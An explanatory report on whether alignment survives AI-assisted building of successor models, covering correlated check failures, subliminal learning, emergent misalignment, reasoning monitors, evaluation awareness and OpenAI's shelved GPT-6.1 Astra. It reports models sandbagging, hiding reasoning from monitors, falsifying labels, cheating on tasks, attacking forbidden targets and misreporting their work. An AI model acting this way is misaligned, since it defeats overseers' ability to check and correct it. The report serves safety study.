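Even if each piece of research is sound, people can combine the pieces wrongly. Suppose three checks each miss a certain fault 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, all three miss it in 0.1% of cases (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001). If they always fail together, they miss it in 10% of cases, and the second and third checks add nothing.

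What a developer should conclude from the checks depends on whether they fail independently or together. If people initially see a 20% chance that a successor is scheming, and all three checks find nothing, the chance falls to about 1 in 4,000 with independent checks but only to about 1 in 41 with checks that fail together, assuming the checks never raise a false alarm.

A small blind spot shared by every check can account for most of the faults they miss together. If three checks each miss 10% of faults independently, together they miss 0.1%. If each still misses 10% but the same 5% of faults are undetectable by all three, together they miss about 5%, or 50 times as many, even if they fail independently on the rest. A hundred more checks with the same blind spot would not bring the figure below 5%.

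Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a successor isn't scheming, but all assume the same theory of how models behave. If the theory is wrong, all ten may be wrong. Shared training data, reviewers with the same biases, and common research methods can also lead several papers to be wrong at once. The way the papers' errors are related can change suddenly, for instance when a successor gains an ability that several methods had assumed it lacked. A developer could simplify the problem by relying on a few key papers, but it would then have to trust whoever chose them, possibly an AI agent.

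Anthropic's experiment has some of this weakness. Claude models proposed the methods, approved the code, ran and judged the Petri audits, and looked for cheating. The public tests are more independent, because other researchers created most of them. But the experiment didn't measure how often the different Claude models miss the same problems, and a developer would need to know that before treating their verdicts as independent.

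After cybersecurity incidents involving its own models, Anthropic reported that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment that severe. It has added tests for that behaviour, but says that finding a model's most worrying behaviour before release remains difficult.

### Two proposed remedies

If people misjudge a kind of work, agents trained on those judgements will learn the same mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues discuss two ways to avoid this, but neither is ready.

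Scalable oversight uses AI or a structured procedure to help people judge work they couldn't judge unaided. It usually splits a hard question into parts that people can check. For example, if the question is whether an experiment shows that a successor is safe, one person could check that the code ran as described and another could check the statistics. In a related method called debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides, and a human judge examines only the step they disagree on.

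Some of the parts will still need difficult judgement. For example, experts may disagree about how much an experiment on a small, deliberately misaligned model shows about a much stronger one. Splitting the question helps only if the parts are easier than the whole. Carlsmith doubts that a crowd of untrained workers could evaluate new string theory this way, however small the parts. He adds that the plan needs people to judge research of the quality that top human experts produce, which should be easier than judging superhuman research.

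Combining the answers is the other unsolved part. Debate suits a chain of logical steps because one false step refutes the whole argument. A safety assessment instead combines many uncertain findings that may be wrong for the same reason, and existing scalable oversight methods have no satisfactory way to account for this. Engineers who write safety cases have proposed diagrams that show which pieces of evidence depend on each other. These could help account for known dependencies, but not unknown ones.

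The second remedy relies on generalisation. Developers would train a model on easier tasks that people can mark, and hope that the skill carries over to harder ones. For instance, they might train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping it learns enough about honesty to design a better test. But somebody would then have to judge the new test, which people couldn't do before. If the existing tests measure honesty badly, the model may learn only to predict their flawed results.

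Carlsmith offers a partial answer. Suppose people can mark physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3. They can train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2. If it does well, that is some evidence that they can trust it on level 3. However, the model could still behave differently on level 3, and the test fails if a scheming model behaves well wherever it expects people to check. A good theory of generalisation would solve the problem, but Pachocki says none exists.

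The remedies could support each other, since better oversight would let people confirm that a skill had carried over. Researchers can also measure progress on both without waiting for superintelligence. Bowkis and colleagues suggest asking one team to hide errors in a collection of research papers and another to find them with AI assistance. This would let developers estimate how much their reviewers miss, though it wouldn't reveal errors that neither team can imagine.

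### Which work to hand over

Developers can already automate the search for remedies to a known failure with reasonable confidence if they have several different tests for it, keep at least one hidden from the agents, and check for side effects. With these safeguards, an agent's bad idea usually wastes half an hour of computing. Developers can also hand over much of the coding and experimental work around that search, because people can inspect samples and rerun important experiments.

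Chen, Wen and Kirchner point out that some failures have no test because they are too new for anyone to have built one, and that others seemed too minor in weak models to be worth testing for but could become dangerous in a stronger successor. Agents can help look for such failures, but nobody can calculate how many they have missed. People also can't yet safely delegate to agents the judgments about whether the tests measure what matters, how much the pieces of evidence overlap, or whether to deploy the successor. Agents can draft these assessments and argue against them, but people must still be able to evaluate the reasoning.

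This limits how fast the plan can go, and so does slower feedback in the research that remains. With training runs of 30 minutes, five agents can train 150 models in 15 hours. If a failure appeared only after a model had worked on a task for three days, the same agents would need 90 days to observe each of the 150 models once. Chen, Wen and Kirchner expect alignment research to slow down in this way as the easier failures disappear, while capabilities research keeps its quicker feedback.

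## Whether alignment carries over to the successor

An AI agent that helps build its successor can introduce its own faults into the new model, and its good behaviour can be lost. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *ReSI* that safety training that works for one version of a model does not necessarily carry over to the next, so developers have to renew it each time.

### How a fault reaches the next model

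Suppose an agent tends to report that an experiment worked when it failed. The successor could end up with the same fault, or a worse one, in several ways:

- The agent writes training data. Some of its examples contain false reports of success, and the successor learns to imitate them.
- The agent grades the successor during reinforcement learning. If it gives high scores to confident reports without checking them, the successor learns to sound confident.
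- The agent writes the training code and the safety tests. A test that searches reports for contradictions would pass a successor that lies consistently.
- The successor trains on hard tasks. If a false report earns a higher score than an honest one, this pressure can bend the honesty it learned earlier, even if the agent did its work well. Pachocki's worry about motivated reasoning is of this kind.

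People can read samples of the training data and remove bad examples. A biased grader or a weak test is harder to notice, because it leaves no bad example to find and makes the successor look better than it is.

### When faults shrink and when they grow

The earlier formula for invented results had a single multiplier, *k*. Splitting it into two parts shows what decides the outcome. This is again purely an illustration and comes from no study:

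next fault = *a*(1 − *c*) × present fault + *d*

Here *a* is amplification, the factor by which the fault would grow in one generation if nobody intervened. *c* is the share that people correct, and *d* is new error, as before.

Let *a* be 1.3 and *d* be 0.01, or one percentage point. If developers correct 30% of the fault in each generation, the multiplier is 0.91 and the fault settles near 0.11. If they correct only 20%, the multiplier is 1.04 and the fault grows without limit. (A real rate would have to stop at 100%, which this one reaches after about 40 generations.) Starting from a fault rate of 2%, the two loops develop as follows:

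| Generations | Correcting 30% | Correcting 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8% | 3.1% |
| 5 | 5.4% | 7.8% |
| 10 | 7.6% | 15% |
| 20 | 9.7% | 34% |

A loop can be stable and still produce a research agent that misreports 11% of its experiments, which few people would want. Correcting half of the fault would hold the misreporting rate near 3%.

The two loops are also very hard to tell apart at first. By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing them would take more than 60,000 test cases per loop after one generation, but only about 300 after ten. A developer using an ordinary test might not be able to tell which loop it was running until the fault had grown several times over.

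Inherited faults are harder to control when generations are shorter. A one-month check finishes before the next model is built if a generation takes three months, but two successors too late if a generation takes two weeks. Suppose the developer of the faster loop runs one check after another, and so corrects only every second generation. If the fault grows by 30% per generation and each correction removes 30% of it, the fault is multiplied by 1.3 × 1.3 × 0.7, or about 1.18, over two generations. The same correction kept the fault from growing in the slower loop, but the developer would now have to remove at least 41% each time. The developer could instead start a check on every model, but each result would arrive after two successors had already replaced the model being checked.

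This assumes that a two-week generation amplifies faults as much as a three-month one. If the shorter generation changes the model less, *a* would be closer to 1 and the delay would do less harm. But people worry about fast loops because two weeks might bring as much change as three months used to. The formula also keeps *c* fixed, but if a fault involved hiding from checks, *c* would fall as the fault grew.

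### Traits hidden in training data

Removing bad examples from the training data may not be enough. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) found that a model can pick up another model's traits from data with no visible connection to those traits. They call this subliminal learning and first described it in a July 2025 blog post, *Subliminal Learning*.

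In the basic experiment, the researchers told a small OpenAI model to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They threw out every answer that contained anything except properly formatted numbers, then trained a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. Although this new training included no text about owls, the copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

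Harmful traits can pass from teacher to student in the same way. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which made it misbehave in general, and then had it generate numbers. They removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A student trained on the remaining numbers gave misaligned answers to about 10% of neutral questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, roughly ten times the rate in the control models.

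In a more realistic version of the experiment, the researchers trained the student model on the misaligned model's written reasoning about primary-school mathematics problems, keeping only solutions that were correct and showed no sign of misalignment. About 8% of the student's answers to neutral questions were still misaligned, including some that recommended murder, compared with less than 1% for the controls.

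Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that explains part of this. The simplest case, in which the student reduces its squared difference from the teacher, is short. Teacher and student start with the same internal numbers, and training then shifts the teacher's numbers slightly, by Δ. Let *J* be the matrix that turns small shifts in those numbers into changes in the output, on whatever data the student sees. One small step of imitation moves the student in the direction *J*ᵀ*J*Δ. The overlap between this direction and the teacher's own shift is

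Δ · *J*ᵀ*J*Δ = |*J*Δ|²

A square is never negative, so imitation cannot move the student away from the teacher, and it nearly always moves the student closer, whatever the data are about. The theorem covers only one small step, so it doesn't show how strong this effect is over a long training run.

The effect requires the teacher and student to share a starting point. Students built on a different base model generally didn't pick up the trait, except with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly started from the same base. A successor pretrained from scratch would therefore probably avoid this particular effect. But developers often make several versions of a model from one base, and they train models on the models' own successful attempts at a task. Cloud and colleagues point out that a model is likely to be misaligned at some stage before its alignment training is finished, and data from that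 period could affect later versions.

Researchers dispute how far these results apply to frontier models. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect is fragile. LoRA saves compute by training small matrices added to a model and leaving the model's original numbers unchanged. In the open models they tested, the effect was strongest with medium-sized matrices and disappeared when training could change all of the model's numbers. It also depended on the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. One model that had acquired a preference for wolves mentioned them in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt used in its training, but in only 12.9% without it. The rate before training was 8.9%.

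*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirms the main finding but reports essentially no effect in the Ministral family of models. Cloud and colleagues themselves call traits such as a favourite animal simplistic, according to Nature Asia.

These are good reasons to doubt that hidden signals are a major danger in frontier training, which presumably changes all of a model's weights. But they may not apply to the most worrying results, which came from GPT-4.1. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't tell whether it uses the kind of training in which the effect appears. Testing a student only for the teacher's trait could also miss the effect, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that a student can acquire a related trait instead.

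### Following a trait over many generations

A single step from teacher to student is weak evidence about what happens over many steps, so Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, tracked a preference for owls through ten generations. They trained three copies of a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters to prefer owls. They then had each copy generate numbers, trained a fresh copy of the original model on those numbers, and repeated the process.

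The three starting models mentioned owls in every answer about choosing an animal. The share of answers mentioning owls fell to 55.6% in the first generation after them and to 21.1% by the tenth. The original Qwen model never mentioned owls in 300 answers.

From the first generation to the tenth, the trait kept about 90% of its strength at each step, so *a* in the formula was about 0.9. The filter was the only correction. A fault like this would fade by itself, but so slowly that small new errors could accumulate. If each generation added one percentage point, the fault would settle at 10%.

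The trait could also persist in a model without showing up in a test of its behaviour. When the researchers removed the system prompt, none of the 180 answers from the tenth generation mentioned owls, although measurements inside the models still showed a shift in the same direction as in the starting models. The researchers then added the tenth generation's internal shift to the original model, again without the system prompt. At the strongest setting, the original model mentioned owls in 19% of its answers.

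This is the closest thing to a public measurement of *a*, but it covers one harmless preference in one small model, trained with LoRA. The researchers chose two of the three lineages because their starting models produced plenty of usable numbers, so the decay rates are not an estimate for models in general.

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, gave models one of seven traits, including sycophancy and general misalignment, and repeatedly trained new copies on their predecessors' writing, in some runs for 20 cycles. Traits mostly held steady or faded, but some grew. In the experiments with free-form documents, a trait grew by 15 points or more on a 100-point scale in only 12 of 270 trials. Growth could also depend on small differences in the training data. In another experiment, superstitious optimism collapsed when the first model had trained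 on 26 examples. It grew when the first model had trained on 24, and later copies ended up writing mostly emojis.

Preference training, in which a model learns to favour one answer over another, gave different results. Each new model learned to prefer its predecessor's answers to those of the original model. Traits reliably grew when each cycle continued training the same model, often while the text stayed coherent. They mostly did not grow when each cycle restarted from the original model.

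Whether *a* is above 1 thus seems to depend a good deal on how developers organise training. Roe and colleagues suggest limiting continual training, which is a practical safeguard but may be unpopular. Companies often update a model on fresh user feedback, and retraining from scratch each time would presumably take more time and computing power.

### When an AI grades the work

A model trained on an AI's grades can be worse than those grades suggest. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), a small Qwen model answered school mathematics problems, judged its own answers without seeing the solutions, and was trained towards the answers it had accepted. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that matched a hidden answer key stayed at about 20%.

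This can happen without any change in the judge. Zhou froze the original judge and showed it wrong answers from before and after the training. It accepted 65% of the earlier ones and 89% of the later ones. The model had learned to make mistakes that look right, and judges from other model families accepted them too. Even when three models had to agree unanimously, they accepted 55% of the wrong answers, so these checks often failed together.

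Simple arithmetic limits the damage:

pass rate − accuracy = (1 − accuracy) × wrong answers accepted − accuracy × right answers rejected

Both acceptance and rejection are rates between 0 and 1, so the gap can never exceed the share of wrong answers. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by preventing the model from writing out its reasoning. When the model could reason first, it got about 84% of problems right and the gap was only 9 points. A frontier model would show little of this effect on school mathematics. But in fast recursive self-improvement, researchers would train successors on problems at the edge of the successors' ability, where their answers are often wrong.

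The remedy that worked was making the judge commit to its own answer before it used the one it was judging. The judge then accepted only 1% of the wrong answers, compared with 72% when it was told to recompute the answer and compare. Using the same procedure as a training reward prevented the problem from developing. But the procedure works only when the judge can solve the question itself and the two answers are easy to compare. An older model may not be able to solve what its more capable successor can, and most research questions have no single answer to match.

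*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) proposes another remedy for the problems of training on AI feedback (RLAIF). A stronger model trains through debate while a weaker judge stays fixed, in the hope that the arguments will make the judge's verdicts more accurate. This is closer to a self-improvement loop, where the older model would usually be the weaker one.

### When training bends values already learned

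Surprisingly, the teacher in Cloud and colleagues' experiment became misaligned through extra training on insecure code that contained no calls for violence. Researchers call this spread from narrow training to general misbehaviour "emergent misalignment". A control model stayed aligned after training on similar code where the instructions explicitly asked for insecure code for educational purposes, so the context of the training evidently matters as well as the code.

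Reward hacking might spread in the same way, because cheating on a test is also a narrow bad habit. If so, a flawed reinforcement learning task could do damage well beyond teaching a model to cheat on similar tasks.

Training on harmless material can weaken alignment too. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) studied open models that had received additional training in reasoning, mostly on mathematics and code. Before this training, the models complied with less than 5% of 313 harmful requests. Afterwards, they complied with 60% to 95%. In a fifth to three fifths of these cases, the model had reasoned its way into helping. For example, when asked how to steal customers' credit card details, one model reasoned that the user might be a security professional testing a shop's defences.

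The models could still recognise harmful requests after the training. When Yong and Bach asked them to classify the requests, they labelled 95% to 99% as unsafe. But this knowledge no longer determined what they did, so a developer who tested only whether a successor could recognise a harmful request would have missed the change.

Adding only 50 examples of safety reasoning to one model's training corrected this fault, raising the model's refusal rate above 95% while preserving its reasoning ability. Frontier developers presumably include such examples already. The result suggests that *c* can be high for a fault that developers know about and can test for. It is less encouraging about unknown faults, because developers wouldn't know which examples to add. Because ordinary training caused this fault, developers would have to check for it in every generation.

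### Two attempts to hold alignment steady

Two groups have tried to keep models aligned through repeated cycles of improvement. *SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitoring system on Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. The model worked on 189 tasks in programming, mathematics and truthful answering, for up to 20 cycles each. The system measured how far each answer had moved from the first one and could stop the process if the distance became too large.

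The distance combined changes in meaning (38% of the total), the statistical pattern of answers (29%), structure (21%) and vocabulary (12%). Its average stayed between 0.32 and 0.35, below the limit of 0.44. Quality rose by 18% in programming and 17% in mathematics, but by only 4% in truthfulness. All 170 violations of the researchers' rules also occurred in the truthfulness tasks, and more than half were fabrications. This fits Pachocki's concern that hard-to-measure qualities improve more slowly.

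The experiment is weak evidence about successors, however, because it apparently never trained one. In each cycle, the model received a new prompt with feedback on its last answer and tried again. The distance also measures change in the text, not in values. "The experiment worked" and "The experiment never worked" would probably score as similar, while a harmless switch from paragraphs to a list would count as drift. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their method could miss misalignment altogether if it was already present in the first answer. They expect that an unmonitored process would have drifted more, but they didn't run one for comparison.

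ReSI, a system built by Zheng and colleagues, retrains a model in rounds. In each round, the system uses automated attacks to look for harmful requests that the current model will fulfil. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, proposes ways to train against the successful attacks, and the system tries them out. A new version replaces the current one only if it is safer and passes two other checks, on following instructions and on answering harmless requests. Both checks compare it with the original model, which is sensible because comparing it with the previous version would allow small losses to add up over the rounds.

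The researchers tested ReSI on four open models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed three successful rounds, two other models completed two each, and the fourth completed one. Each run stopped when no further version passed the checks. The protection extended to X-Teaming, an attack that adapts over a whole conversation and was not included in the training. The attack's average success rate fell from 86% to 31%.

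The checks protected only what they measured. One of the models, Ministral, stayed close to its original score for following instructions, but its accuracy on difficult science questions, which the checks didn't cover, fell from 71% to 66%.

ReSI shows that developers can automate the correction of a known weakness over a few rounds. It calls its method recursive only in a "bounded, operational sense", since the model under repair changes while the procedure and tests stay fixed. That model never becomes the researcher, so its remaining faults cannot affect how the next round works. The rounds also aim to improve safety rather than ability, whereas a frontier successor would go through a great deal of training that might undo earlier safety work. A real loop could therefore have a much higher *a* and *d* than this experiment.

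Most published work has similar limits, and Chen and colleagues found few closed loops of any kind in their survey.

### What would count as evidence

Good evidence that alignment persists would come from a line of models in which each one really helps to build a more capable successor. It would need several features that existing experiments mostly lack:

- Each model writes training data, grades answers and designs tests for the next, so that faults have every opportunity to pass on.
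- People outside the project keep a set of tests that no model in the line ever trains on, and use it unchanged throughout.
- Researchers plant some known faults at the start and look for them inside the models as well as in their behaviour.
- They measure each successor before and after correction. Otherwise, a low fault rate could mean either that little carried over or that people removed a lot.
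- A second line, built without help from the earlier models, shows which faults would have arisen anyway.

The line would also have to be fairly long. In the illustration above, a test of ordinary size could distinguish a stable loop from an unstable one after about ten generations.

No public study appears to meet these conditions. Vo and colleagues followed a planted trait for long enough, but their models never became more capable and only wrote numbers for their successors. Anthropic's test with Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 involved a more capable successor, but only one.

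Developers could quickly reveal a trend by running the same hidden tests on all their recent models and publishing the results, but this wouldn't show how much of the trend came from AI's part in the work. A small version of the full experiment would answer that better and need not be expensive. Vo and colleagues ran their entire study on one rented graphics processor.

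## Whether tests and monitoring can reveal a failure

Unlike researchers who plant a fault in a model and then check its successors for it, a developer with a new frontier model usually doesn't know what to look for. It therefore collects several kinds of evidence and hopes that any serious fault will show up in at least one.

### The kinds of evidence

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can't show |
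|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | That the model can do a task | That it is unable to do a task it failed |
| Alignment tests | How it behaves in situations that testers arrange | How it behaves elsewhere, or when it doesn't suspect a test |
| Monitoring of reasoning and actions | What it does in real work, and sometimes why | Intentions that appear in neither |
| Examination of internal activity | Traces of a tendency that the model doesn't express | What most of the activity means |
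| Staff judgement | Odd behaviour that nobody thought to test for | Faults that look like good work |

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, Astra had to pass alignment tests and go through a period of restricted use before most staff could use it as a coding agent. Automated monitors now check Astra's reasoning and actions whenever it uses tools.

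Different kinds of evidence can make up for each other's weaknesses. A monitor that sees only actions would detect an agent deleting a database. Deliberately poor safety research would be harder to detect, because an honest agent with too little skill produces the same poor work. The agent's written reasoning may reveal whether it was trying.

Looking inside the model might reveal this too, but researchers understand only a little of what they find there. Vo and colleagues could detect a hidden preference for owls because they knew to look for owls. Pachocki hopes to train monitors with direct access to a model's internal activity. These could work alongside monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI is still investigating this approach.

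### Why written reasoning can reveal intent

An agent that wants to fake a test result has to work out how the test measures success, choose a change that will fool it, and check that the change worked. If this is too hard to do in one go, the agent has to write out the steps, and a monitor can read them. OpenAI doesn't score these steps in training because an agent punished for suspicious reasoning could learn to leave it out and keep faking results.

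OpenAI hid the written reasoning of o1-preview, its first reasoning model, from users. Pachocki says the company did this mainly to protect the reasoning from pressure to supervise it, and secondarily to make the model harder for rivals to copy.

Monitoring a model's written reasoning can reveal only what the model needs to work out in writing. A bad habit that takes no reasoning may never appear in the text. Still, Pachocki argues that this monitoring covers exactly the extra ability a model gains from reasoning.

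In July 2025 Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called this a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety. They included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Pachocki now gives three reasons why the method is becoming less reliable:

- Models increasingly mix reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning alone.
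- Models are getting better at thinking about their own reasoning and shaping it.
- Models can do more without writing any reasoning at all.

### What OpenAI measured in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's main test uses a second model as a monitor. Astra does a task, and the monitor answers a question about it, such as whether a hint influenced Astra's answer. The monitor sees only the reasoning, only the actions and outputs, or everything. Its score depends on both the share of cases it catches and the share of innocent cases it clears, so a monitor that flagged every case would score badly.

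Astra's reasoning was less revealing than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most reasoning lengths. Monitors that saw everything also generally did worse on Astra. The main cause is that Astra writes less and often leaves out the evidence the monitor needs. Most of the gap closes when Astra reasons at length. It didn't close in two tests, where Astra's reasoning justified an answer as if Astra had reached it independently, although the testers had influenced it.

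Monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra than on Sol. Some of the improvement is real, because Astra's final answers more often acknowledge a hint. But in one test of secret data leaks, Astra scored better only because it was worse at hiding the leak.

OpenAI and AISI also measured abilities that could help a model to evade monitoring:

| Measurement | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
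| Obeys an instruction about how to write its reasoning (OpenAI, reasoning of medium length) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| The same kind of test (AISI) | 48% | 93% |
| Mathematics it can solve without written reasoning, in human working time (AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Deliberate wrong answers that a reasoning monitor catches when the model has orders to evade it (OpenAI) | nearly 100% | under 11% |

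The instructions in the first two rows were harmless, such as using only lowercase letters, but they matter because a model that can control the form of its reasoning might also be able to control what the reasoning reveals.

The third row gives the length of problem the model solves half the time. AISI warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result. But *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reached a similar estimate, probably 15 to 40 minutes, from 37 tests that cover more than mathematics. The same researchers had predicted, using data up to April 2026, that models would pass 7 minutes by 2028. Their estimate for Astra is rough because Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the tests.

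The last row concerns sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. OpenAI told both models to sandbag on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and their accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. The first layer of OpenAI's regular monitoring system, which has access to everything the model does, caught almost none of this from either model, even when the model had not been told to hide it. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably.

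These results show what Astra can do when instructed. OpenAI notes that its findings come largely from such tests, but says it takes the trend seriously. One result comes closer to showing how Astra tends to behave. OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy, and a monitor that read only Astra's reasoning caught every successful attack. When OpenAI also told Astra that such a monitor was watching, the monitor caught substantially fewer successful attacks, although nobody had asked Astra to hide anything.

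A monitor that also saw the actions still caught every attack on the decoy. In another test, Astra had to solve a difficult mathematics problem in secret while it wrote software, and a monitor that saw everything always noticed. OpenAI therefore believes Astra can't hide long reasoning inside innocent-looking text. Plans that need long reasoning should remain visible for now, but models can do a growing range of tasks without writing out their reasoning. If the figure in AISI's test grew as much again in the next generation, it would pass four hours, though one jump is weak evidence of a trend.

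Monitors also do better when their makers know what to look for. In a test of sabotage inside a copy of OpenAI's systems, a monitor built for the test caught nearly every case when it could see everything. But OpenAI's regular monitoring sometimes failed to give a case high enough priority to page the security team.

OpenAI released Astra because it judged the model to be better aligned than Sol, and it considers alignment more important than monitoring. However, part of the evidence for better alignment comes from monitoring. OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent, and a monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. The company says it identified misbehaviour by judging the models' reasoning, so if Astra's reasoning reveals less than Sol's, the monitor might have missed more of Astra's misbehaviour. This could account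 for the whole difference if the monitor was less than half as likely to catch misbehaviour by Astra as by Sol. That seems unlikely for actions as conspicuous as deleting data, but more plausible for subtle deception.

The cause of the decline is unknown. OpenAI is fairly confident that its training didn't directly grade Astra's reasoning to any significant degree. It says it will not accept a further loss of monitorability "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that alignment carries over to new situations, but it hasn't said where the limit is. According to the blog post *Astra is hard to monitor*, within a year monitoring that relies on reading the model's reasoning will very probably no longer be able to do its present job. That forecast could prove too pessimistic if OpenAI finds the cause of the decline and reverses the trend. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra already calls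 for ways to audit alignment that go beyond reading the reasoning.

### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If the model behaves differently as a result, good test results may not carry over to real work. Transformer raises the concern that Astra might be faking good behaviour to pass.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found written signs of evaluation awareness in 41.1% of Astra's samples at a very high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum setting. The figure for the older GPT-5.5 was 27.7%. When OpenAI replayed Codex tasks, the rate was 9.6% for Astra and 2.8% for Sol, compared with 0.76% in the original conversations.

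Testers can make models less likely to recognize tests by making the tests more realistic. A judge that compared Astra's replayed tasks with the originals mistook the replay for the original 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had shown awareness of being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so awareness that the models expressed in writing doesn't explain the improvement. It might still be explained by awareness they didn't write down, and Astra writes less than Sol.

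In Apollo's simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo thinks low rates like Astra's are not substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction, because Astra often recognised the tests and Apollo had only three days for them.

A small test can easily miss a rare fault. If a model falsifies labels in 0.17% of runs, a test of 100 runs has about an 84% chance of finding no cases. Over a million runs of real research, the same model would falsify labels about 1,700 times.

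### The ceiling on capability tests

METR measures ability by a model's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes half the time. It gives the model tasks of many lengths and fits a curve to the results. In June 2026 it tried this with GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some of the tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that the result depended on how METR scored the cheating:

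- about 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure
- about 71 hours if METR leaves out the runs with cheating
- more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success

METR doesn't consider any of these numbers robust. The lowest number makes sense for an employer who wants honest work. But it is less reassuring for someone worried about what the model could do, because finding a way to cheat can take a lot of skill.

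METR is also running out of hard tasks. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in its suite take people 16 hours or longer. Even a perfect score on those five would leave a model's true ability uncertain, because a model that can do 70% of such tasks would pass all five about 17% of the time, and one that can do only half would pass all five about 3% of the time. Longer tasks are expensive to create, because a person would have to spend nearly seven working weeks on a task to establish that it takes 270 hours.

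The choice of tasks affects the results for older models too. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that METR's time horizon estimate rose by 55% for GPT-5 and fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4 when METR introduced its current task suite and testing software in January 2026. METR doesn't seem to have published a time horizon for Astra or any other model newer than Sol.

Accurate capability tests matter for recursive self-improvement (RSI) because developers' policies tie stronger safeguards to capability thresholds. OpenAI concluded that Astra is below its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, but says that its capability tests give only a lower bound. If a model deliberately underperformed, or if the tests were so easy that a strong research assistant and an exceptional one would score alike, the safeguards could come one model generation too late.

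### GPT-6.1 Astra

Testing sometimes stops the release of a bad model. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex in October 2026. On 28 September it announced that it wouldn't, because the model was worse in two ways than GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old. The new model was less honest about what it had and hadn't done. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe, according to the Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes.

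The new model was also better at complex tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model showed less "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is finished. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it is hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope and still have it push through obstacles. The improvement and the regression may have had the same cause, since some obstacles an agent meets are there to restrain it.

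*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Jain as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and on how it reported its work. The news reports attribute the decision to shelve the release to OpenAI, without naming the person who made it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which deals with dangerous capabilities, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI has since proposed that the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist should approve frontier training, and that staff should record their dissents. Sam Altman, the chief executive, described the cancellation as normal business, because the model would not have been good for users.

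OpenAI kept the base model, the network before reinforcement learning. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, the company plans to find the root cause of the deceptive behaviour, train the base model again with rewards for the right behaviour, and build later GPT-6 models on it.

The case is good evidence that a developer can notice a regression and give up a launch because of it. But the conditions were favourable, because OpenAI already had tests for both faults and could compare the model with a recent predecessor. The decision also covered only release to customers, and a model can work on its successor without being released.

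If a fault originated in the base model, every version trained from that model could share it. Suppose they all did, and the tests missed it 20% of the time. If OpenAI trained five versions and the misses were independent, the chance that at least one faulty version would pass would be 67%. A pass after several attempts is therefore weaker evidence than a pass on the first attempt, unless the developer knows what it fixed.

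### Failures that the tests don't cover

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released, shows how much can depend on the choice of test. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test with very difficult cybersecurity tasks and a tempting target that the model had no permission to attack. At maximum effort, Sol attacked the target in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, cites a similar comparison, 48% against 0%, to support calling Astra the company's most aligned model.

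AISI also simulated difficult cybersecurity tasks with different forbidden targets that seemed reachable over the internet. Astra completed an unauthorised attack on outside software in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for GPT-5.5 in a smaller set of runs, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. This reversed the result of the other test, in which Astra looked much safer than Sol.

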